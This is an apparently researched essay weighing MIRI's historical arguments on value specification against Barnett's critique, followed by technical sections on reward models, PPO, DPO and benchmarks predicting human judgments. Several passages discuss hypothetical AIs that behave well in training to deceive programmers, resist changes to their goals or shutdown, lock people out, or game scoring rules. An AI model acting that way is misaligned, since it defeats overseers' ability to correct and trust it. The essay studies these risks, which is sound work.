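Bensinger also argues that acquiring part of the intended goal doesn't push an AI to acquire the rest. An AI with half of the capabilities it could use will tend to want the others, because they would help with whatever it is trying to do. But if training has given an AI a strong liking for carbon atoms, which is part of the way to valuing diamond, that liking puts it under no extra pressure to acquire the rest of the goal. He says the same of an AI with half of human values.

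1a3orn disagrees, because training gives more detailed feedback as a learner improves. An AI that has learned never to lie, but hasn't learned that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will get some cases wrong and be corrected. Simulated robots learn the same way, stumbling forward before they can walk cleanly.

This seems right as a description of training, provided that someone notices the remaining mistakes and the AI isn't hiding them. Bensinger's point holds better for the AI's own motives once training is over. An agent usually has reason to keep its current goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. Yudkowsky uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders. An AI that cared only about carbon would have a similar reason to refuse a pill that made it care about people.

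But there are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might have the final goal of being motivated by compassion. If an AI acquired only half of human values, but that half included a wish to improve or to let people correct it, it would have a reason to acquire the other half. However, the MIRI list reports that the institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about.

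Missing part of human values could also leave people with nothing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another entry in the book's supplement, distinguishes an AI that has only some human values from one that has all of them but gives them little weight. For example, suppose an AI divides its resources between titanium cubes and human flourishing, in shares $c$ and $h$, so as to maximise

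$$0.99\sqrt{c} + 0.01\sqrt{h}$$

The square roots mean that each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before. The AI would give people about 0.01 percent of its resources, which could be plenty if it controlled a galaxy. If training had instead given it an equally weak liking for recordings of happy faces, the recordings would get that 0.01 percent and people would get nothing.

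### Prediction and steering in the 2025 book

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement to their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Accuracy converges; steering does not." They imagine training an AI to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any method that works will produce an AI that expects the sky to be blue, grey or dark, but not plaid. More data and computing power may fix its remaining mistakes, but extra power doesn't correct what an AI steers toward in the same way.

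The supplement also uses Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has let his failure to get the grapes change his prediction of how they taste. If he later refuses to buy them cheaply from a rabbit who can jump higher, he misses out on something he wanted. The supplement concludes that minds work better when they keep their predictions separate from their steering.

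The supplement's claim about training is more careful than the "bites back" slogan. It says that nobody has a simple scoring rule, safe from gaming, for how much an AI is trying to bring about what people want. 1a3orn's objection does not refute this claim, because although a loss function can score what an AI does, a system that behaves well for some other purpose might also score highly.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, another entry in the supplement, describes another source of trouble, which involves no strategy or deception. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. These drives lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. A much smarter AI, or one with more control over what it sees, might find better ways to satisfy its drives than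 painting barns.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the history of evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them want as many descendants as possible. They report an informal poll that asked more than 1,500 of Yudkowsky's Twitter followers whether they would pay an imaginary dollar to have a million children each carry one of their chromosomes. About 49 percent declined. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to having 21,739 children, which is a million divided by 46. But a parent passes on only 23 chromosomes to a child, so the figure should be about 43,500. The authors warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the sample wasn't representative and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

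One reader pressed MIRI to answer an objection based on selective breeding, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Breeders watch how animals behave and choose the tame ones, which looks more like what AI developers do than natural selection does, and the resulting animals really are tame. But a dog doesn't behave well in order to get through the breeding programme and then do something else, so the comparison is weakest against Bensinger's strongest point, that an AI might do this in training.

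The authors also argue that no one could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, because very good prediction involves steering. The critic in *Reason* replies that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but that this doesn't mean it could control the weather. A system that only predicts would simply be unable to make certain predictions. This is a reasonable defence of limited predictors, but it means giving up some accuracy for safety, which developers may not want to do.

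*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a more serious reply to the book. Because language models begin by learning to predict human writing, they have to learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". The essay grants that an AI can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. But the strategic AI in Bensinger's example already has an unwanted goal when it works out what its programmers want, whereas a model that understands honesty before it has any lasting goals might acquire honesty as one of them.

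But a model learns about flattery, approval and deception from the same writing, at about the same stage. Feedback could also make seeking approval a lasting goal.

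## What the earlier writings said was hard

Much of the 2023 argument was about what MIRI's writers had said in the past. If they once said that machines would struggle with something GPT-4 does easily, they have a claim to retract. Barnett says it doesn't really matter whether their arguments were mistaken ten years ago, and that their present arguments matter far more. But the old texts help identify which part of the problem language models could have made easier.

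People read these texts in three ways. On the crudest reading, MIRI predicted that AIs would fail to understand what people value, and GPT-4 proved the prediction wrong. Barnett rejects this reading at the start of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He says he isn't accusing MIRI of making that prediction, and that if readers remember only one thing from the essay, it should be this.

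In Barnett's reading, MIRI expected two separate difficulties. The first was value identification, which means producing a usable function that rates outcomes. The second was getting an AI to care about maximising that function. He thinks GPT-4 makes only the first look easier.

Yudkowsky says his work on the complexity of human values was about what has to get into an AI's preferences. He told Barnett in 2023 that MIRI was talking about this "always in every instance", and never about getting something into the predictive model.

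### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content meant getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly. Acquisition meant building an AI that could learn to make such decisions, and structure meant building one that wanted to learn.

He thought only structure was unique to his field. Acquisition was probably harder in absolute terms, but an AI that couldn't learn complicated things wouldn't be intelligent enough to need the safeguards. He also thought that, given the right structure, programmers might in theory supply the content just by answering the AI's questions on gut instinct.

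In 2001 Yudkowsky did not expect advanced AIs to be ignorant of human values, and he already treated what they would want as the special problem. His document from that year is weaker evidence of his later views, because by June 2006 he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics.

Yudkowsky wrote this during an email argument with Bill Hibbard, who had published a proposal for safe superintelligence in 2001. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then use what they learned as the basic values of more powerful machines. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

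Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

On 6 June Yudkowsky answered that the AI is the code, so nobody hands it the code to check. He argued that early in its development the AI can't make molecular smileys, so no one corrects it for counting one as a smile. By the time it can make them, it gives a few frowning programmers very little weight against a vast number of smileys.

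Six days later he granted that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, but he worried about which of them it would put in the category it had learned to value. The table simplifies his example.

| Item | Label in training | If the AI learned "a smiling person" | If the AI learned "anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a smiling person | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Photo of a frowning person | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
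| Photo of a cat | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley | Never shown | Not a smile | Smile |

Both rules fit every label the AI has seen. More intelligence would help the AI notice that molecular smileys aren't people, but its goal would still be whichever rule the programmers had built in.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) developed this into a general argument about learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles.

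A black-and-white image two pixels on a side has 16 possible versions, and there are 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After someone has labelled ten of the versions, $2^6 = 64$ sortings still fit the labels. Any unlabelled version is a smile in exactly half of those sortings. The examples alone can't determine how to classify it, so the answer depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

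He illustrates this with a story he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on half of their 200 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

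In reply to the emails, Hibbard said that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. By 2004 he had also dropped the idea of fixing in advance how the machine recognizes happiness, and wanted it to keep learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky answered in the 2008 essay that the AI might then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

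Hibbard was right that a machine could learn ordinary human categories without anyone writing them down, and language models have since done so to a considerable extent. But his proposal still depends on what the machine counts as agreement. If a copy of an approving programmer counts, the machine could make such copies instead of earning people's approval, just as it could make tiny smiley faces instead of making people happy.

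*Magical Categories* is some of the best evidence for Barnett's argument, although he doesn't discuss it in his essay. In it, Yudkowsky says novices think the problem is to force an AI to obey instead of following its own desires. He thinks the real problem is "one of communication", because no set of training examples can fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". This suggests he didn't think conveying the category was the easy part.

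The essay also fits Yudkowsky's later reading, because Hibbard planned to use the learned category as the machine's values, so a mistake in the category would be a mistake in the machine's preferences.

At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has given the AI exactly his own concept of a smile. The result is still disastrous, because once the AI is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. The mistake was to ask for smiles. The AI cares about them exactly as Hibbard defined them, though it might look like an AI that understands but doesn't care. One reader commented that such an AI would behave well early on mainly to trick its programmers, since the few smiles it got by pleasing them would be trivial compared with what it could produce later.

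### Understanding English too late

In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett guesses that MIRI expected AI to understand language only shortly before it reached human-level general intelligence, too late for that ability to help with alignment. This would explain why specifying objectives looked so difficult.

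Bensinger objected in the 2023 discussion that a forecast about when AI will master language has no bearing on why alignment is hard. Another participant pointed out that the writer had gone on to compare language with chess, where programs took only a few decades to get from legal moves to beating grandmasters. The remark was about how quickly superintelligence might follow, and Yudkowsky's short compliment isn't enough evidence to conclude much more.

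Bensinger did admit that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. But he said it didn't make alignment look easier, because MIRI had never given poor language ability as a major reason alignment looked hard.

A narrower claim about ignorance does have some support. MIRI's writers expected a superintelligence to understand people, but they did not expect such capable language models to exist well before it. One reviewer of Barnett's essay remembers the old belief as roughly that a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, but that this was no help because it would kill us.

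The same problem of timing appears in Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Richard Loosemore had objected, much as Hibbard did, to the idea of a "dumb superintelligence", a machine that is clever enough to overpower humanity but disastrously misinterprets what its makers wanted. Bensinger grants in his title that the machine would know what they wanted.

In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers a "seed", an early AI that will improve itself until it is superintelligent. Its programmers write its utility function before they fully understand human values. Their imperfect understanding still determines what the AI does even after the AI itself understands those values fully.

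Bensinger then asks why the programmers can't tell the seed AI to adopt better values once it is smart enough to understand them. He answers that they would have to write this instruction in code too, and there is no "ghost in the machine" that already knows what they mean.

Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about the function it was given, but not about what the programmers intended when they wrote it. Judging by the quoted passage, he seems to be right that the slogan did not originally describe an AI that receives a correct specification of human values and disregards it. The passage supports his claim that writing the function was supposed to be hard. It also supports Yudkowsky's reading, because the function is the seed's own preferences.

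### The research papers and the cauldron

By the middle of the 2010s, MIRI was describing the problem in technical papers. In the 2023 discussion, a participant defending MIRI said that it had taken care to explain in its first research agenda, in 2014, that bad language skills weren't the problem. Barnett quotes a version of the agenda that he dates to 2017. That version describes a hypothetical superintelligence that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects.

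According to the earlier writings, developers have to make a system pursue the intended goal. A system could be smart enough to figure out the goal and still not pursue it, just as humans understand what natural selection "intended" and still use contraceptives. Yudkowsky says that MIRI was always making this point.

The paper also says that people's intentions are complex, vague and dependent on context, so writing them out in full for a machine is implausible or impossible even for simple tasks. It proposes that the machine learn them from data, just as programs can learn to identify cats in photographs even though nobody could write a rule for doing so.

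So by then MIRI had concluded from the complexity of value, as Barnett does, that AIs have to learn human values. Language models do seem to be progress on that learning. However, MIRI used "the value learning problem" to mean the whole task of building an agent that would "learn and act according to" its operators' preferences, and learning the preferences is only part of that task.

A sentence in Soares's 2016 paper on value learning separates the difficulties more clearly: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Soares assumes that someone already has a model of a human, so the knowledge exists. The difficulty he describes is getting the preferences out of it, which is the middle step that Barnett says MIRI once treated as hard. This is only one sentence, though, and "safely" could include what happens when an AI acts on the result.

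In a talk the same year, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard. He answered with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function, which it then optimises with disastrous results. Barnett takes this to mean that the difficulty of identifying the right values was one of the main reasons Yudkowsky expected alignment to be hard. Barnett calls this his best interpretation and urges sceptical readers to check the transcript.

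In 2017 Soares discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cares about.

The broom might not stop pouring even when the cauldron looks full. Suppose its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and it is only 99 percent sure that the cauldron is full because there might be a leak it hasn't noticed. If another bucket would make it 99.9 percent sure, pouring that bucket raises its expected utility by 0.009. The utility function has no term for a wet floor, so spilling water doesn't offset the gain. If Mickey subtracts points for spilled water, the broom may stop pouring but lock him out of the room in case he empties the cauldron.

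Soares thought the critical work was to design a good process for learning values and to make sure the learned objective was correctly connected to a "sorta-argmax" process, which picks roughly the highest-scoring action. These two tasks are close to Barnett's two difficulties. Soares added that better value learning would let people be less precise about what they want, but that it raises basic problems not found in ordinary machine learning.

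Bensinger explained in 2023 that the cauldron examples were meant to show that even small tasks are hard to express as a ranking of possible states of the world, not that an AI would misunderstand the word "fill". An AI has to be able to maximise the ranking without doing serious damage, and he sees no obvious patch that would ensure this. He also sees nothing that obviously makes it easier to aim an AI at such a task through training.

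His explanation shows that the broom was not meant to be bad at English. But it supports Barnett at least as much as Yudkowsky, because the difficulty of defining a ranking arises before anyone tries to make an AI follow it. A participant on MIRI's side of the discussion conceded that "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment".

Another commenter replied that people are already aiming AI systems at low-impact tasks through training, so a theory that implies they can't must be wrong somewhere. The commenter expected MIRI to answer that this will stop working once AIs make plans that humans can't supervise. If that is MIRI's view, the cauldron example illustrates it poorly, because a human supervisor could easily see that the floor is wet.

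### How good the value function had to be

Some of the most explicit statements come from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about alignment. Its page on value identification calls the complexity of value "a central foreseen difficulty". On another page, which Barnett assumes Yudkowsky wrote, the author wishes for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns how good it is. The author reasons that a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the universe, so having this function "probably solves the whole problem".

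That statement makes sense if its author assumed that a designer can install any function as the AI's goal, but it would be strange if the author thought an AI might know the function and ignore it. Arbital's page on the complexity of value seems to rest on a similar assumption. Its author says that AIs have no natural desire to be nasty, but that making a nice one is hard because niceness "requires a lot of work to specify".

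The page about the universe also distinguishes writing human values down directly from writing a program that works them out from evidence. The shortest such program might be much shorter than a direct description of the values. But the page says that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for one had survived initial criticism.

Barnett takes this as evidence that Yudkowsky still considered value identification unsolved in 2017. But the function on that page has to return human value "in all its glory", whereas Barnett asks only for an ordinary person's judgment. *Magical Categories* also sets a high standard. In it, Yudkowsky says that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody was on life support then. People today have to argue about such cases before they know what they think, so copying their existing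 answers would not be enough.

Two of Yudkowsky's own writings give Barnett a reply. In the 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky describes the judgments that "you would make", presumably meaning an ordinary person's. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says he isn't demanding perfect alignment with human values, and that merely getting an AI not to kill nearly everyone is already too much to ask of current techniques.

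This shows that Yudkowsky would accept an imperfect outcome, but not that he thought an average person's verdicts were accurate enough for a powerful optimiser to maximise, given the danger of extremal Goodhart. So Barnett can show that MIRI called the function hard to produce, but he has less support for claiming that MIRI meant a function only as good as an average person's judgment.

### The note of May 2024

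In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. Its central example, the Outcome Pump, isn't an AI, and he says he would have used an AI if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. The essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters in his larger argument because it affects how complex a thing people must get an AI to want.

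One reviewer of Barnett's essay calls it implausible to deny that the story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a parable about AI. *Magical Categories*, published in 2008, a year after the story, gives the reviewer some support. In it, Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how hard it is for an AI to learn a concept from examples, and he refers readers to the earlier essay for the difficulty of describing the concept directly. So by then he was using the story in an argument about AI, as evidence that it is hard to say what we want.

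This is consistent with the note, which allows for a larger argument, but it makes the note's account of that argument look incomplete. In 2008, anyone who hoped to build a concept into a machine already faced the difficulty of describing it.

Barnett answered that he was criticising the larger argument, not the parable. He said that if people had a reliable function for rating outcomes, an AI would only need to care about that function, which is simpler to refer to than the whole of human value. Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect "blackbox" function would at most simplify some approaches to alignment. He said those approaches would still be too hard, because nobody knows how to make an AI care about any particular thing.

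Yudkowsky also objected when Barnett called this a problem of outer alignment. He said that someone else invented the distinction between inner and outer alignment years after the essay, and that he doesn't consider it clear. Barnett said he was only using the term as a description. Yudkowsky is right about the chronology, but Soares made a similar distinction in his 2017 talk, before the terms appeared in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues.

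Barnett has since taken some of the blame for the confusion. In 2023 he had complained that Yudkowsky was answering a "stock character" who kept making the same bad arguments. A year later, in a review of his own essay, he wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language and that people had predictably misread him. He also thought he had been wrong to adopt MIRI's framing of the problem. His restated point is that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a subtly wrong goal exactly and literally, but that language models mostly do what the user meant.

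### Whether both readings can be right

Yudkowsky and Bensinger repeatedly denied that a superintelligence would misunderstand human values, so GPT-4's common sense does not refute MIRI's position. At most, it contradicts their expectations about how early AI would acquire common sense.

The other two readings are much closer to each other than the argument between Barnett and Yudkowsky suggests. For most of this period, MIRI's writers pictured an AI with a utility function chosen by its programmers. In that design, writing the function down and putting it into the AI's preferences are nearly the same task. A passage about how hard it is to specify human values therefore supports both men, as Bensinger's seed and Hibbard's smile detector do.

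Machine learning now lets people train a model to rate outcomes without making any AI pursue those ratings. Earlier writers had little reason to distinguish these two tasks, so it is unclear from many of their sentences which one they meant.

Where the earlier writings distinguished producing the function from putting it into an AI's preferences, they usually said that both were hard. Soares did so in his 2017 talk, and MIRI did so in its agenda. Yudkowsky's "always in every instance" is fair if he means that MIRI wanted the function in order to put it into an AI's preferences, but too strong if he means that MIRI never treated producing it as a difficulty in its own right.

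Barnett is therefore right that MIRI should count some progress here, provided that a language model's judgments can serve as the function. How much less pessimistic MIRI should be depends on how much of the problem this was. Soares says he has long thought that "the lion's share" lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and a defender of MIRI in the 2023 discussion called choosing the right target "a smaller but nontrivial additional step". The older passages Barnett quotes don't indicate which part was larger. A reader who knew MIRI mainly from the cauldron and burning building examples could reasonably have thought that choosing the target was most of the problem.

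## How models learn to predict human judgments, and how well

Barnett's claim of progress holds only if a model's judgments come close to an ordinary person's. The reward model used in training on human feedback is the closest existing thing to the function he describes. Researchers have also tested how well language models predict people's choices in experiments, their survey answers and their moral verdicts.

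### Fitting a score to people's choices

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a shirt. The chatbot writes two answers, A and B, and a rater picks A. The reward model that learns from such choices usually starts as a language model trained on a lot of text, so it can already process both answers. Developers replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single score, $r$.

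A formula then turns two scores into a prediction about the rater. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 88 percent of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. Training compares only answers to the same request, so the score of an answer about wine stains can't be meaningfully compared with the score of a poem. If A scores far higher than B, the formula predicts that nearly everyone will pick A, but A may be only slightly better.

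Training minimises the average of this loss:

$$-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\right)$$

This is the logarithmic score from the example of the blue and grey sky, applied to a rater's choice instead of the weather.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
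|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If 88 of 100 raters pick A, a score gap of 2 gives almost exactly the lowest average loss, about 0.37. Widening the gap to 4 would raise the average to 0.50, because the loss for the 12 raters who pick B would be much larger. The loss therefore favours accurate probabilities for what raters will choose, whether or not the raters are right. Some developers take part of their comparisons from other language models or automatic checks, and for those comparisons the score predicts the model's or check's verdict instead of a person's.

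Stiennon and colleagues used this method at OpenAI in 2020 to train a model to write summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to many kinds of instructions in 2022.

### Where a prediction becomes a training signal

Up to this point, nothing acts on the scores. That changes when developers use them to train a second model, the one that will talk to users. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes this model's high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so training tries to maximise

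$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

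where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like the formula for the Outcome Pump, this one multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor that depends on how well the outcome satisfies the request.

If the model originally wrote A and B, the two answers with a gap of 2, equally often, then with $\beta$ at 1 the ideal solution favours A over B by 88 to 12, the same split as among the raters. Malik and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main training runs, which makes A about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely as B in the ideal solution. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction, so a prediction that 12 percent of people would prefer B can help produce a system that almost never writes B.

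Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts by rearranging the ideal solution to give the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the model's own probabilities:

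$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(d(\text{chosen}) - d(\text{rejected}))}}, \qquad d(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Under DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it, so the model can predict the raters better only by writing differently. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used test of reward models, treats DPO as a form of "implicit reward modeling" and evaluates models trained with it alongside ordinary reward models.

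A separate reward model gives people a function that rates answers, which they can inspect before any system learns from it. Barnett calls this middle stage value identification, and DPO skips it. DPO also complicates Bensinger's remark that training an AI to predict things doesn't make it care about them, because DPO's loss has the form of a prediction but directly changes what the model does. However, the loss changes only the model's tendency to write certain answers, and several different goals could produce the same tendency.

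A reward model that predicts human judgments more accurately doesn't reliably train a better language model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 candidate answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. More accurate reward models usually picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. Reward models with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. Some high-scoring reward models helped very little, apparently because they had been built from a different model than the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training.

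### How often reward models are right

In RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four answers to the same request and succeeds if the one correct answer gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The test has 1,865 requests in six categories, one of which uses different scoring because it allows several correct answers. The best model in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) still lists it as the best ordinary scalar reward model, with the same average.

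These results mostly measure agreement with programs, checked answers or other language models' judgments, so they are not the rate at which models predict people. For an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", a program decides which answer is correct, but a hurried rater might well prefer a livelier answer that has a "u" in it. A high average can also hide large differences between kinds of judgment. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that judges answers against written criteria it has learned. It scored 81.9 on precise instructions, against 64.1 for a Skywork model, but 72.4 on safety, against 96.7 for the Skywork model.

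*DualEval* (2026) compares reward models with people more directly, using 891 pairs of answers for which a human had picked a clear winner. A proprietary reward model scored the winner higher in 71.5 to 87.5 percent of cases, depending on the subject, and a public one did so in 57.3 to 70.8 percent. Both did best on mathematics. The public model's result on coding, 57.3 percent of 195 pairs, is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

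The proprietary model matched the human verdict on about 75 percent of the 891 pairs. Whether this is good depends on how much people disagree. Suppose that on every pair, three-quarters of people prefer one answer and the rest prefer the other. A perfect predictor of the majority would match a randomly chosen rater 75 percent of the time, while another person would match that rater only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5$ percent of the time. A score of 75 percent could therefore come from a perfect predictor when people are divided or a mediocre one when they all agree. Because the study has only one human verdict per pair, we can't determine which explanation is right from its data.

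Disagreement can't explain all the errors, though. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify which answer suits a particular person's stated preferences. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 percent in every subject, while the benchmark's "oracle", an upper bound on performance, was close to perfect. Larger models didn't always do better. In one family of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three subjects.

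### Predicting choices in experiments

Yudkowsky's wishes concern what people would choose in all sorts of situations, not just how they judge text. The most ambitious attempt to predict such choices is Centaur, a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes data from 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that in almost every experiment, the model predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' own models did.

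Critics suspected that Centaur might be predicting people's choices from their earlier choices, without using the rules of the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left button eight times in a row will probably press it again. Two studies found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices, though each study covered only four experiments.

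Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested more thoroughly whether past choices alone explain the models' success. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then kept the past choices but hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received. The models lost 75.7 percent of their improvement from training and fell below chance, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

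The same study found a more serious limit in how well the trained models predict new kinds of experiments. Training improved one small model's average logarithmic loss from 0.731 to 0.528, which is like raising the probability it gave to each actual choice from 48 to 59 percent. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. But on eighteen experiments unlike those in training, only three of the fourteen trained models did better than the best language model without such training. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Centaur itself. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training, Centaur predicted people's responses less accurately than a model made for the task, and when it took the test as a participant, it kept following outdated rules far more than people did.

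*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it. Barnett could accept this, since he asks only for accurate judgments. But without a mechanism, it is hard to predict which new situations the model will get wrong, and a powerful AI would create many new situations.

Training a language model to be an assistant seems to make it slightly worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gathered records from 208,021 participants and compared plain language models with versions trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. The plain versions predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the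 gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

The researchers suggest that models initially learn people's errors from their writing, and that later training replaces some of these errors with correct answers. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that training on raters' choices can also make a model's responses less human-like, and that training directly on human responses reversed much of the difference.

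This doesn't show that assistants have lost their knowledge of people. In the tests by Binz and colleagues, the model continues a transcript as if it were the participant, so its score depends on what it tends to write as well as on what it could predict if asked. Further training doesn't always make a model's predictions worse, since Centaur predicted people's behavior in new tasks better than the model it was built from.

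### One person and the average person

Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting people in general, and it needs a different baseline because people don't always give the same answers twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each, then used language models to predict each person's answers to a standard social survey. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, 79.5 percent of their answers were the same.

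| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own reports, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |

That is close to the human baseline. But the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of the same people's choices in economic games played for real money, and the simulated players remained more rational than the real ones.

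A model can also achieve high accuracy by always predicting the most common answer. If 70 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 70 percent of the time but can't identify who will answer no. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked for this problem in "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. The twins came from an earlier project that had asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. The twins predicted 71.7 percent of answers correctly, which is about 88 percent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers.

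Wang and colleagues recreated twelve experiments in which different groups saw different versions of a question. They checked whether the twins reproduced the average effect of changing the version, and whether each twin's answer differed from its group's average in the same direction as the real person's. The last column below gives the result of the second check as a correlation, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no information about individuals.

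| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

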